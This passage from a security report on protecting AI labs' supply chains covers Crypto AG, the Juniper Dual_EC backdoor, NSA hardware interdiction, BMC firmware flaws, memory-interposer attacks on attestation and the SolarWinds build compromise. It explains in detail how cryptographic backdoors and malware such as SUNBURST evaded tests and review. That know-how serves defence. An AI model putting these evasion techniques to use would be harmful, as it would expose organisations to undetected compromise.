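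Supporters see this as a way to enforce export controls that smugglers now evade. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But that November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

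The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips and lets it choose the type. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections would give smugglers time to move the chips. In mid-November, negotiators were still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

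A location check differs from a kill switch because a chip can answer a challenge without accepting commands, but the check would still add code and keys that an attacker might abuse. The drivers and firmware that Nvidia already supplies are a larger exposure for an AI lab. Even if the current H20 has no backdoor, a government could still ask Nvidia to ship one later.

### Checking a supplier

Starting with the suppliers at the top of the ranking, the lab traces beneficial ownership, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the company. It needs to check voting power as well as economic stakes, because someone who owns 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of a supplier can control both with only a 26% economic stake in the supplier. Public registers are less helpful than they were, since the EU's highest court ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022 and the United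 States exempted domestic companies from its reporting rule in 2025. If the lab can trace ownership only as far as a trust or nominee, it should ask the supplier for the names of the people behind it and treat a refusal as a reason to restrict the product.

The next step is to list every country whose government could put pressure on the supplier, not just the one where it has its headquarters. An American company may have engineers in China who can approve code, or a British subsidiary that runs its login service. The lab then has to decide which of these governments it is worried about. A US lab defending its weights against China may be comfortable with a supplier subject to section 702, but the lab's foreign customers may not be.

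Buying from a domestic supplier does not guarantee secure equipment either. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) concludes that the Swiss government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, but it also recounts the case of Omnisec, another Swiss manufacturer, which the broadcaster SRF identified as having sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies and the bank UBS.

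The defender should also find out who can approve a release, how many people must agree and who can overrule the engineers. At Crypto, the designs came from an outside body that the engineers could not identify, and managers stopped them from fixing obvious flaws. In 1977 the chief executive fired an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic. Frutiger had apparently fixed the flaws in Syria's machines without permission. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that executives stopped using it after 50 machines. A defender may therefore learn more from a supplier's current and former technical staff than from its ownership documents.

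A lab should check separately who controls updates, because the people who approve a release may not be the ones who deliver it. It should establish who can change software on its machines without its consent, whether the lab can delay an update, and whether the supplier can send it a different version from the one other customers get. BAC's ordinary customers received ordinary pagers, so Hezbollah could not have judged the safety of its own pagers from theirs.

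Even thorough checks can fail to show who controls a supplier. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company. Swiss specialists did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, and a year later they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The police investigated again in 1994, questioning a former salesman whom Iran had jailed and 20 other people connected with the company. According to GPDel, they traced the ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, and closed the case in 1995 without identifying the owners. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since autumn 1993 but did not tell the police.

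An AI lab has no police powers, and a signed declaration from a supplier is weak evidence if its managers are involved. In 1994, Crypto's chief executive went on Swiss television and denied allegations he knew were true. According to the CIA history, this may have saved the operation. The CIA sold the company's assets in 2018, and the full story came out in 2020. The Swiss authorities, which could inspect the machines they bought and influence their design, appear never to have received a weak machine from Crypto.

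## Checking cryptography built into a product: the Juniper backdoor

Inspecting a product can protect a customer who cannot find out who controls the supplier. But encryption is unusually hard to inspect, because a product with weakened encryption still connects, encrypts and passes its tests. The best-documented recent case involves NetScreen, a line of firewalls from the American company Juniper Networks. These devices also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between two sites as it crosses the internet. An AI lab might use a VPN to copy checkpoints from one data centre to another.

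Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reverse-engineered the firewalls' software to work out what had happened (*A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, 2016) and later added dates (*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, 2018). In October 2008 Juniper released version 6.2 of ScreenOS, the NetScreen operating system, which used Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA-designed generator that RSA also adopted. By August 2012 an intruder had replaced one constant in Juniper's copy of the generator, and Juniper unknowingly shipped the new constant for more than three years. Somebody later added a hidden password that gave anyone who logged in with it remotely full control of a device. Juniper found both changes in an internal code review and disclosed them on 17 December 2015.

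### How Dual_EC works

Encryption software needs numbers that outsiders can't guess. It usually gets them from a generator, which turns a small secret called the state into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's state can calculate every number it will produce.

Dual_EC does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a particular equation. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two such points to get a third. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times, and a computer can do this quickly even for enormous numbers. Nobody has published a practical way to reverse the multiplication, which would mean starting with two points P and Q and finding the number e for which P = eQ.

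The generator has two fixed public points, P and Q. If the current state is s, each round produces two numbers:

output = the x-coordinate of sQ, without its first two bytes

next state = the x-coordinate of sP

Now suppose that an eavesdropper knows e. From the output, he works out the point sQ and multiplies it by e:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, so the eavesdropper can predict the rest of the stream without learning s. The same thing happens with ordinary numbers. If Q is 7 and e is 5, then P is 35. A state of 12 gives an output of 12 × 7 = 84 and a next state of 12 × 35 = 420. The eavesdropper can get that next state by multiplying the output by e, since 5 × 84 = 420. With ordinary numbers anyone could find e by dividing 35 by 7, but the curve has no practical equivalent of division.

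The two missing bytes hardly slow the attacker down, because they have only 65,536 possible values and he can try each one and check the result against the next output.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this attack in 2007. Whoever chooses Q can pick the secret number e first and calculate Q from it, and nobody else can tell Q from a random point. Replacing Q therefore takes the ability to eavesdrop away from anyone who knew e for the old Q and gives it to the person who made the new one.

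Juniper used its own Q instead of the one the NSA had recommended. It has never explained how it generated that Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone knew the matching e before 2012.

### Why the safeguards failed

In 2013, after press reports based on the Snowden documents strongly implied that the NSA had designed Dual_EC to be breakable, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS had two protections. One was Juniper's own Q, although the intruder had already replaced it with theirs. The other was a second generator, an older design called X9.31, which was supposed to take Dual_EC's output as its input, so that an eavesdropper would see only X9.31's output and could not recover the points.

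Checkoway and colleagues found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. It was meant to fill a 32-byte space in memory, eight bytes at a time, in a loop that continued until a counter reached 32. But the routine that called Dual_EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop exited immediately. That routine had also put 32 bytes of raw Dual_EC output in the same space, and the rest of the system used them as if they had come from the second generator.

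An eavesdropper still needed to see enough of that output. When two VPN devices connect, each sends the other a nonce, a random number that makes the session unique and is usually unencrypted. Each device also creates a secret number, which it uses to agree on the session's encryption key. ScreenOS took both numbers from the same generator, so an eavesdropper could work out the secret number from a long enough nonce.

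Before version 6.2, ScreenOS nonces were 20 bytes long. If they had stayed that length, an eavesdropper would have had to guess the other 12 bytes of the x-coordinate, which have about 10²⁹ possible values. Version 6.2 lengthened the nonces to 32 bytes, 30 of which came from a single point, so the eavesdropper had to guess only 2 bytes, which have 65,536 possible values. Checkoway and colleagues know of no security benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes.

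The order of the numbers also mattered, because the attack reveals only what the generator produces after the nonce. Version 6.2 began generating nonces in advance and gave them priority over the secret numbers, so the nonce usually came first. An eavesdropper could then decrypt a connection using only its recorded traffic.

To test this, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q whose secret they knew, and recorded and decrypted three kinds of VPN connection. One used the older IKEv1 protocol with a password shared by both ends, which the researchers knew but a real attacker would have had to guess. A long random password would have protected that connection, but not one using the newer IKEv2, which does not mix the password into the encryption keys in the same way.

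As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all the 2008 changes. Each could be an innocent mistake or an ordinary design choice, but it is striking that so many arrived in one release. Researchers can't determine the reason from the firmware alone, and Juniper has not released the internal records that might explain it.

### Who was responsible

Juniper Networks (2020) wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that it believed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" had carried out the intrusions, but it did not name a country. According to the letter, the attacker had entered a company network and gained the ability to change the ScreenOS source code.

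Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) gave a fuller account and attributed the changes to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In 2012 the hackers stole a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, then returned and altered the code on a server where Juniper prepared new releases. Juniper noticed intrusions in 2012 and 2014 but thought they were separate attempts to steal trade secrets.

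Bloomberg relied on two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document it reviewed. This makes Chinese responsibility probable, but it is one news organisation's account of unpublished evidence. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive proof. Who added the hidden password is even less certain. Bloomberg dates it to 2014 and attributes it to the same group, but Checkoway and colleagues date the first affected release to April 2013 and say the two changes appear unrelated.

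Juniper said it adopted Dual_EC at the request of a customer it did not name, according to SecurityWeek. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the customer was the Pentagon, which had made the generator a condition of some future contracts. The Pentagon declined to discuss this. Checkoway and colleagues found that Juniper never sought federal certification for its Dual_EC generator, which is odd if the company added it to win federal business. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report, but later said it could not find the report.

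Nobody has publicly identified a victim whose traffic the intruders read, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because passive decryption leaves no trace on the firewall. According to NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the password flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in October 2025. The password had been public for almost ten years by then, so the listing is little evidence about the original intruders.

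### Can a backdoor serve only its maker?

American intelligence officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that they can exploit and others can't. In theory, Dual_EC is a strong candidate, because someone who knows P and Q but not e gains nothing from watching the output. There is no public evidence that anyone has calculated e from the two points.

The intruder at Juniper only had to replace Q with their own value and update the stored answer that the software used to test itself, because ScreenOS already exposed the generator's raw output. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a collection of cryptographers' reactions from the days after the disclosure, raised the possibility that an American backdoor had laid the groundwork for somebody else's.

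Juniper wrote in its letter that Dual_EC "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. That may well be true of the break-in itself, but Dual_EC clearly helped the intruder afterwards. A better objection is that an intruder who can edit source code can plant any backdoor, as the hidden password shows. But the password was a cruder tool. It left a login record unless the intruder deleted it, and anyone who found it could use it. After Juniper published corrected software, the Dutch security firm Fox-IT found the password in six hours, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015). The new Q left no record on customers' devices, and finding it in the code did not reveal the secret number needed to use it.

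Checkoway and colleagues argue that building an equivalent weakness into a clean product would take far more extensive changes, which reviewers would be more likely to notice. Their argument is persuasive, although the password also went unnoticed for well over a year. The NOBUS claim therefore holds only as long as nobody can change the constant Q. To keep such a backdoor to itself, an intelligence service would have to protect Q in every product that contains it, including on companies' own servers.

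Juniper's first repair only restored the original Q, so if anyone knew the matching e, the update gave them back their access. In 2016, Juniper announced that it would remove Dual_EC from ScreenOS.

### What a customer can check

A lab should ask its suppliers where the constants in their cryptography come from. A good answer lets an outsider repeat the calculation, for example by hashing a published phrase with a standard function and using the result to choose a point on an elliptic curve. This makes it unlikely that anyone knows a secret relationship between that point and another. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) reports that when NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual_EC, it cited the lack of any description of where the default points came from.

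Missing records can also make people suspect sound cryptography. P-256, the curve on which Juniper ran Dual_EC, comes from a starting number, or seed, that the NSA supplied without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). In October 2026 an Anthropic team discovered that the NSA had produced the seeds for P-256 and related curves with an ordinary random-number function, started from the computer's clock. Valsorda confirmed the result with a separate program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

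The discovery limits how much the NSA could have manipulated the choice. Even if it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable results, it would have had about a billion options. The known technique for deliberately reaching a weak curve was based on having about 10²¹. Nobody has explained why some usable seeds were never published, but Valsorda's estimate allows for that. The question took more than 25 years to settle, though a page of notes from the 1990s could have answered it.

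The next check is to compare the delivered software with a trustworthy reference. Outsiders found both of Juniper's problems by comparing the affected releases with the corrected ones. Customers had no corrected release before December 2015, but they could have compared each new version with the previous one. Cryptographic constants should almost never change, so the supplier should explain any that do.

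A better check is for a trusted reviewer to read the source code, build the product from it and compare the result with the shipped version. The comparison would have revealed the new Q if the intruder altered only the copy on the release server, as Bloomberg's account may imply. If the intruder altered the main source code, the two versions would have matched, and only a reviewer who questioned the constant itself would have noticed the change.

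The product's own tests are a poor substitute, because the intruder had changed the expected answer along with Q. An AI lab needs to get the expected answer from an independent source, which is easy for a standard constant but impossible if only the supplier can vouch for the value. Certification can also miss problems. An accredited testing laboratory approved ScreenOS for using X9.31 without noticing that X9.31 never ran. For the most sensitive uses, an AI lab can choose software with a machine-checked proof. *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017) provides one for the random-number generator in a widely available encryption library.

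A lab should avoid relying on one supplier's encryption for anything as valuable as its weights. If the lab encrypts a checkpoint with separate software before sending it through the VPN, an eavesdropper who breaks the VPN gets only the encrypted checkpoint. The two layers must use different random-number generators, since a flaw in a shared one could expose the keys to both.

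## Receiving hardware that may have been intercepted or altered

A lab can choose an honest supplier and still receive a server that somebody altered on the way. The clearest evidence of a state doing this is a 2010 internal NSA newsletter article from the Snowden files, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*. In it, an NSA manager describes how the agency diverted servers and routers bound for its targets to a secret location. Staff there installed beacons, implants that later contact NSA computers, and sent the equipment on. Two photographs show people carefully opening a package and a "load station" implanting a beacon. The package held a Cisco-branded router, according to TechRadar's *Photos reveal NSA tampered with Cisco router prior to export*.

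One of the targets was Syria's state telephone company. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* recounts that the NSA planted beacons in equipment the company had ordered for its internet backbone. Several months after delivery, one of the beacons made contact. Mobile-phone traffic crossed the same backbone, so the NSA could also collect records of who called whom and where the callers were. A 2013 slide describes another operation, in which the NSA intercepted an order from a Chinese manufacturer for a network that carried classified phone calls. The agency also learned in detail how that target bought its hardware and expected this knowledge to help with later operations.

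A related catalogue, NSA's *ANT Product Data* (2008), lists implants for particular products. DEITYBOUNCE hid in the BIOS, the first code a computer runs when it starts, on four models of Dell server. Someone without technical training could install it from a USB stick. Another implant, for an HP server, combined altered firmware with a small radio. If the server's owner removed the accompanying spy software, the NSA could use the firmware to reinstall it. The catalogue also covers firewalls from Juniper, Huawei and Cisco, and describes the Cisco implant as "widely deployed". However, the NSA could install several of these implants over the internet, so the catalogue doesn't show how many were installed by intercepting shipments. *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Der Spiegel's finding that nothing in the documents the magazine saw suggested the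 manufacturers had helped.

In its *Customer Recommendations*, Cisco denied working with any government to weaken its products. It added that the newsletter identified no specific Cisco product or implant technique. That was true of the newsletter, but the catalogue had already named two Cisco firewall lines. In May 2014, Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama that such allegations were undermining confidence in American technology, as Scuiletti reported for PBS NewsHour.

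The documents reveal little about the scale of interdiction. The newsletter calls it one of the hacking unit's most productive methods but gives no numbers. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) notes that the newsletter does not explain how the NSA got hold of the packages, though other documents suggest that undercover agents may have done some of this work. The Intercept's later review concluded that supply-chain operations seemed rare compared with phishing and ordinary hacking.

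There is even less evidence about other countries. American agencies believed that French intelligence could read the computers and fax machines it had supplied to Senegal's security services, but this belief rested on one source with indirect access. In 2009 the agencies admitted that they lacked the technology to detect such operations reliably. A defender therefore can't estimate how often China or Russia alters a shipment, and the shortage of public cases is only weak evidence that they rarely do.

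### The disputed Supermicro reports

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added spy chips the size of a grain of rice to motherboards made for Supermicro, an American server company. It cited 17 anonymous sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple and Amazon denied the report unusually bluntly, and American and British security officials said they had no reason to doubt the denials.

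Supermicro (2018) told its customers that the reporters had not produced a single affected board. It then hired an outside firm to test a sample that included the type of board pictured in the article. Supermicro (2018) reported in a second letter that the firm found no malicious hardware. The test is useful evidence, but the company under suspicion commissioned it, and a clean sample can't rule out tampering with a few boards outside the sample.

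Bloomberg returned to the story in February 2021 with broader claims. According to the trade publication DCD, it reported that the Pentagon had found thousands of servers sending data to China in 2010, that Intel had a similar incident in 2014, and that the FBI had been investigating since 2012. The NSA replied that it could not confirm the incident Bloomberg described had ever occurred, according to Supermicro (2021). Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, objected that the new article relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and asked why no spy chip had turned up in public. Bloomberg has never retracted either article, but the allegation remains unproven. At least its main claims are probably wrong, given the many denials and the fact that there is still no public physical evidence.

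The technique itself is feasible. In *Modchips of the State*, a talk from December 2018, the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that an outsider could make a chip communicate with the BMC, the small computer for managing a server remotely, without complete knowledge of the motherboard's design. Supermicro had argued that this was impossible. Hudson's implant replaced a tiny resistor on the wire that carries firmware from a storage chip to the BMC. It could only turn ones into zeros, but blank storage reads as all ones, so it could insert a short program there as the data went past. The prototype was slightly too big to hide and worked about once in 80 attempts, but an intelligence service could presumably build a smaller and more reliable one.

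Hudson nevertheless agreed with Supermicro that a factory is a poor place to plant a chip. Workers there seldom know where a standard board will end up, so someone other than the target may receive the altered board and find the chip. Someone who intercepts a parcel alters only the target's machine. These articles therefore give a lab little reason to avoid Supermicro, but the risk of interception is a good reason to inspect the hardware it receives from any brand.

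### Firmware as a hiding place

An attacker usually doesn't need to add a chip, because a server already contains dozens of components with their own firmware. The most attractive of these is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which can reinstall the server remotely, imitate a keyboard or USB drive, rewrite the BIOS and, on many boards, read the main memory. The NSA has warned that organisations often neglect to secure these controllers.

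BMC firmware is stored in a chip on the motherboard, so wiping the disks and reinstalling the operating system leaves it untouched. In their July 2026 draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson rate firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres and point out that it can survive even a replacement of the disks. They say the same of UEFI, the modern successor to the BIOS, and warn that anyone who rents a whole server may be able to plant an implant there. A lab that rents a server may therefore inherit an implant from the previous customer, even if nobody tampered with the hardware during shipping.

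CVE-2024-54085 is a recent flaw in MegaRAC, software from the American company AMI that several server makers install on their BMCs. It let anyone who could reach the BMC over a network bypass the login, and it received the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. AMI released a fix in March 2025. The Hacker News' *New Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability* (2025) notes that each server maker then had to build the fix into its own firmware, and that customers had to take machines out of service to install it.

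Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities that June, making it the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA did not name the attackers. The flaw was accidental, but someone with brief access to a server in a warehouse could have used one like it to install an implant.

There are probably many more firmware flaws. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 flaws that the company's researchers found in data-centre BMC firmware, along with nine working exploits. In 2026 HD Moore used AI models to search the firmware of 40 manufacturers and reported 123 confirmed findings in *Lights Out*.

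### Shipping and seals

A lab that buys its own servers can run the checks below itself, but a lab that rents servers has to get the cloud company to run the checks and show the results. None of these checks helps if the supplier secretly works for a state, as Crypto AG did.

The first precaution is to make the lab's shipments hard to recognise. An interceptor needs to know which shipment to take, so the lab can buy from a distributor's general stock and name the final destination as late as possible. Cisco's security chief said in 2015 that the company had shipped equipment for some sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to them.

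Direct shipping reduces the number of warehouses where somebody could open a box, and an escort or tracker can reveal a detour. None of these measures detects tampering at the factory. An escort may also have to hand the goods to customs officers, and a tracker can show that a box stopped for six hours but not what happened to it.

Seals reveal careless or hurried opening. Printed security tape is weak because a state can copy it. A better seal has a random pattern, such as glitter varnish over the case screws. The supplier photographs the pattern and sends the photographs to the lab separately, and the lab should compare them with the seal before anyone opens the machine. Even a perfect seal on the case would not have revealed DEITYBOUNCE, because an operator could install it with a USB stick after opening only the carton.

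### Inspecting a sample

Next, the lab can open some of the machines to photograph and X-ray their circuit boards. X-rays reveal chips buried between the layers of a board or disguised as simpler parts. NCC Group's *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* explains that an attacker who modifies a finished board has to attach the implant with wires that a trained eye can see. If the attacker changes the design before manufacture, there are no extra wires to find. X-rays may also miss a counterfeit chip that has the same packaging as the genuine one.

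Inspectors need a clean board for comparison, preferably from a separate purchase, since every board in one shipment could have the same alteration. Even then, they will find differences between unaltered boards. When an outside firm took apart a Supermicro board after the Bloomberg story, it found a suspicious-looking component attached to a test point, but an X-ray showed it was an ordinary inductor. If inspectors wrongly flag 1% of clean boards, checking 10,000 clean boards will produce about 100 false alarms.

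Suppose a lab receives 10,000 servers, one of which is altered, and inspects 100 at random. The chance that the sample includes the altered server is 1%. If inspectors recognise an implant only half the time, the chance of finding it falls to 0.5%. For a 95% chance of finding it, the lab would have to inspect 9,500 servers without missing anything, and few labs could inspect that many.

The result is very different when an attacker alters many machines:

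| Altered servers among 10,000 | Chance that 100 random inspections include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 300 | 95% |

Sampling is therefore a reasonable check on a factory and a very poor one against interdiction, where the attacker may alter a single machine.

A lab can reduce the risk from altered servers by waiting until after delivery to assign each server's role. If it picks 20 of the 10,000 at random to hold its encryption keys, an attacker who altered one server has only a 0.2% chance of having altered one of those 20. Twenty servers are also few enough to inspect thoroughly. Random assignment works less well for servers that run the model, because a large share of them load the full weights and an attacker could get the weights from any one of those.

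### Comparing the firmware

Unlike an X-ray, a firmware check can cover every server. The lab calculates a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) of each component's firmware and compares it with the hash the manufacturer publishes. This catches an altered copy as long as the manufacturer's original has not been tampered with.

The main difficulty is getting an accurate copy of the firmware to check. If the lab reads a BMC's firmware through the BMC itself, an implant can supply a clean version. In 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant in HPE's management controllers that blocked updates while reporting that they had succeeded. Reading the storage chip directly with an external device is safer. That would have caught iLOBleed but not Hudson's implant, which left the stored firmware unchanged and altered the data on its way to the BMC. Hudson also chose the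 area that holds the machine's settings, which differ between servers and so have no published hash.

Whatever the comparison shows, the lab should overwrite the firmware on arrival with a version it obtained separately and clear the old settings. This removes many undetected implants, but it doesn't remove added chips, and some components have firmware that customers can't read or replace.

### What attestation can prove

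Hardware attestation is a chip's cryptographic report of its identity and the firmware it is running. As the server starts, each stage of software measures the next before running it. A protected chip then signs the measurements with a secret key, and another computer compares them with the expected values. Attestation catches altered firmware and substituted chips without anyone opening the case. Guo and Tomlinson recommend these protected chips as a defence against UEFI attacks.

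Attestation covers only the components that take part in it. On some servers, the protected chip that signs the measurements is separate from the processor, and an implant on the wires between them can change the measurements before the chip signs them. Standards are also incomplete. Participants in a January 2026 workshop still listed attestation and traceable components among the industry's priorities, according to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026).

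Physical access creates a more serious problem for confidential computing, which encrypts a program's memory so that even the server's owner can't read it. Customers rely on attestation to confirm that this protection is on. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks using an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, then extended the approach in TEE.fail with the company Synkhronix.

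| Attack | Design | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Passes the start-up checks, then redirects access to older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Read and changed protected memory on Intel's SGX; defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Records encrypted traffic to DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX |
| TEE.fail | Records encrypted traffic to current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from Intel systems and secret keys from programs protected by AMD's SEV-SNP |

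WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the processors' memory encryption, which always produces the same result for the same data at the same address. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values. The researchers could work out the signing key by watching the processor sign something. They could also use a stolen Intel key to make a task appear to be protected by an Nvidia AI chip when it was not.

Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, so attestation alone can't show that a server is safe after an adversary has handled it. Someone who held the machine in transit could have extracted its key and installed an implant that uses the key to sign false reports. The low prices cover only equipment, and the attacks also took considerable skill, but states have people with that skill.

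These were laboratory demonstrations, and there is no public case of a state using them. They also attacked the processor's memory modules, whereas AI chips have their main memory inside the chip package, where interposers like these would not fit. RAND's highest security level would still require further protections in the AI chips themselves.

A lab should therefore open its most sensitive servers and check the memory sockets before relying on their attestation. For the few machines that hold encryption keys, it could also install processors and memory it bought separately. A lab that rents servers has to control who can touch them for as long as it uses them, because a technician could insert an interposer long after the servers pass inspection.

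### Quarantine

The last step is to run new servers on an isolated network, without weights or real passwords, and record every connection they try to make. This catches an implant that contacts its operator soon after starting. It would probably have missed the Syrian beacon, which stayed silent for months, and it can't catch a radio that doesn't use the network.

A long quarantine is also expensive. If a server costs $300,000 and has a useful life of four years, each idle month wastes $6,250, or $62.5 million for 10,000 servers. A few days is more realistic for most machines, and is long enough to replace the firmware and collect attestation reports. Servers that hold keys can stay in quarantine longer.

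Some of the restrictions should stay after the quarantine ends. The management network should have no route to the internet, so that a beacon in a BMC can't contact its operator directly. Moore recommends giving each BMC its own network port, because on many servers it shares one with the main system and ends up behind firewall rules that administrators wrote for the server. He also advises using a different username and password for every device and turning off IPMI, an old remote-management protocol. An implant can still try to send data out through the server's ordinary traffic, so the lab has to monitor that too.

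If a machine fails any of these checks, the lab should disconnect it and keep it rather than send it back, because the supplier might erase the evidence, either deliberately or during a routine repair. The lab can then inspect every other server from the same shipment, which is a far better use of an X-ray machine than inspecting a random sample.

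## Securing the build system: the SolarWinds compromise

A server that passes every inspection on arrival will still receive software updates for years, and an intruder in a supplier's build system can alter those updates before the supplier signs them. The best-documented case is Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the Texas company SolarWinds.

### How the intruders altered Orion

SolarWinds never established exactly when or how the intruders got in. *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, which the company published in January 2021, dates the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. By May 2021 the company had found signs of the intruders from at least nine months before October 2019, according to its report *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, so they were probably inside by January 2019. They used stolen credentials to study the development systems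 and read some employees' email. SolarWinds thought they had most likely got in through an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing or phishing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later wrote that the earliest confirmed access was through a VPN weakness, according to the trade publication TechTarget.

The intruders' first change to Orion was harmless. Adam Meyers, who led the security firm CrowdStrike's investigation for SolarWinds, traced it to 12 September 2019. He explains in NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that the code only checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor. SolarWinds unknowingly shipped the trial change in its October release, which showed the intruders that their code could reach customers.

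In February 2020 they returned with SUNSPOT, a program they had written for Orion's build servers. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* reconstructs how it worked:

1. Once a second, SUNSPOT searched the running programs for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that directs a build.
2. When it found one, it read the tool's instructions from memory to see whether the product was Orion.
3. It calculated the hash of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and continued only if this was the exact version the intruders expected.
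4. It saved a copy of that file and replaced it with a version containing a backdoor, SUNBURST, before the compiler (the program that translates source code) could read the original.
5. It waited for the build to finish, then put the original back.

Much of this design was meant to prevent failed builds, which SolarWinds' programmers would have investigated. If a programmer had edited InventoryManager.cs, for example, the hash would not have matched and SUNSPOT would not have replaced the file. The added code also switched off compiler warnings around itself, so nothing unusual appeared in the build logs. The intruders could also tell SUNSPOT to finish any swap in progress before it stopped, because killing it halfway could have left the altered file on the server.

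SolarWinds released the infected versions between March and June 2020. In June the intruders removed SUNBURST from the company's systems, six months before anyone there knew about it.

### Why code review and signature checks both passed

The intruders' altered file existed only on the build server, and only while a build was running. They never changed the repository, where programmers store and review the code, so SolarWinds' reviewers could not have seen the alteration.

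Customers' computers accepted the infected file because it carried a genuine SolarWinds signature. The company's own build server had produced the file, and SolarWinds signed it as it did every release. A published hash would not have helped either, since SolarWinds could only have calculated it from the infected file.

Comparing an update with the previous version could have exposed the changed constant in Juniper's firewalls, but it would have been less useful for SolarWinds. Every Orion update contained new code, and the intruders gave theirs a name that resembled an existing Orion feature.

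### What SUNBURST did at the customer

SUNBURST ran inside one of Orion's own components. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, it did nothing until its file was 12 to 14 days old. A customer who tried the update on a test machine for a week would have seen nothing suspicious. SUNBURST also ran only on computers that belonged to a Windows domain (a centrally managed group of machines), and isolated test computers often don't belong to one. A lab should therefore test updates on a machine that closely resembles its real ones, with the clock set forward a few weeks.

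After the delay, SUNBURST looked for security and analysis tools. If it found certain programs or drivers, it stopped and tried again later. It disabled some security services by changing their startup settings. It stored the names of the tools as hashes, so analysts could not read them directly in the code.

SUNBURST then looked up an internet address containing the victim's encoded network name, which let the intruders choose whom to pursue. Depending on the answer, it either shut down permanently or contacted a server for instructions. Its traffic imitated the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate feature of the product. Commands arrived as strings of letters and digits scattered through what looked like routine technical data. SUNBURST stored its findings in Orion's own configuration files.

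The intruders installed further tools at the victims they cared about, then switched to stolen passwords and, in some cases, forged login tokens. FireEye found that they routinely removed their backdoors once they had another way in. Deleting the infected update in December 2020 was therefore not enough to remove the intruders.

### How FireEye found it

Several people had noticed something wrong before December. In July 2020 Steven Adair, the founder of the security company Volexity, traced suspicious activity on a client's computers to what might have been a bad SolarWinds update. He told NPR that he hadn't had enough evidence to report it. Three months later another security company, Palo Alto Networks, found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion. The two companies investigated together but didn't identify the cause, and SolarWinds closed the case.

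The US government also missed the compromise. Its network-monitoring system, Einstein, detected only known threats and did not scan software updates. The intruders also rented servers inside the United States, and the NSA looks for attackers mainly in foreign networks.

FireEye discovered the operation because a member of its security team saw that an employee seemed to have two phones registered to his account. She called him and learned that he had not registered the second one. Over the following weeks, FireEye found that an intruder had stolen the tools the company uses to test its clients' defences, and it traced the break-in to Orion. It reverse-engineered the program, found SUNBURST and telephoned SolarWinds on 12 December 2020. FireEye published its findings the next day.

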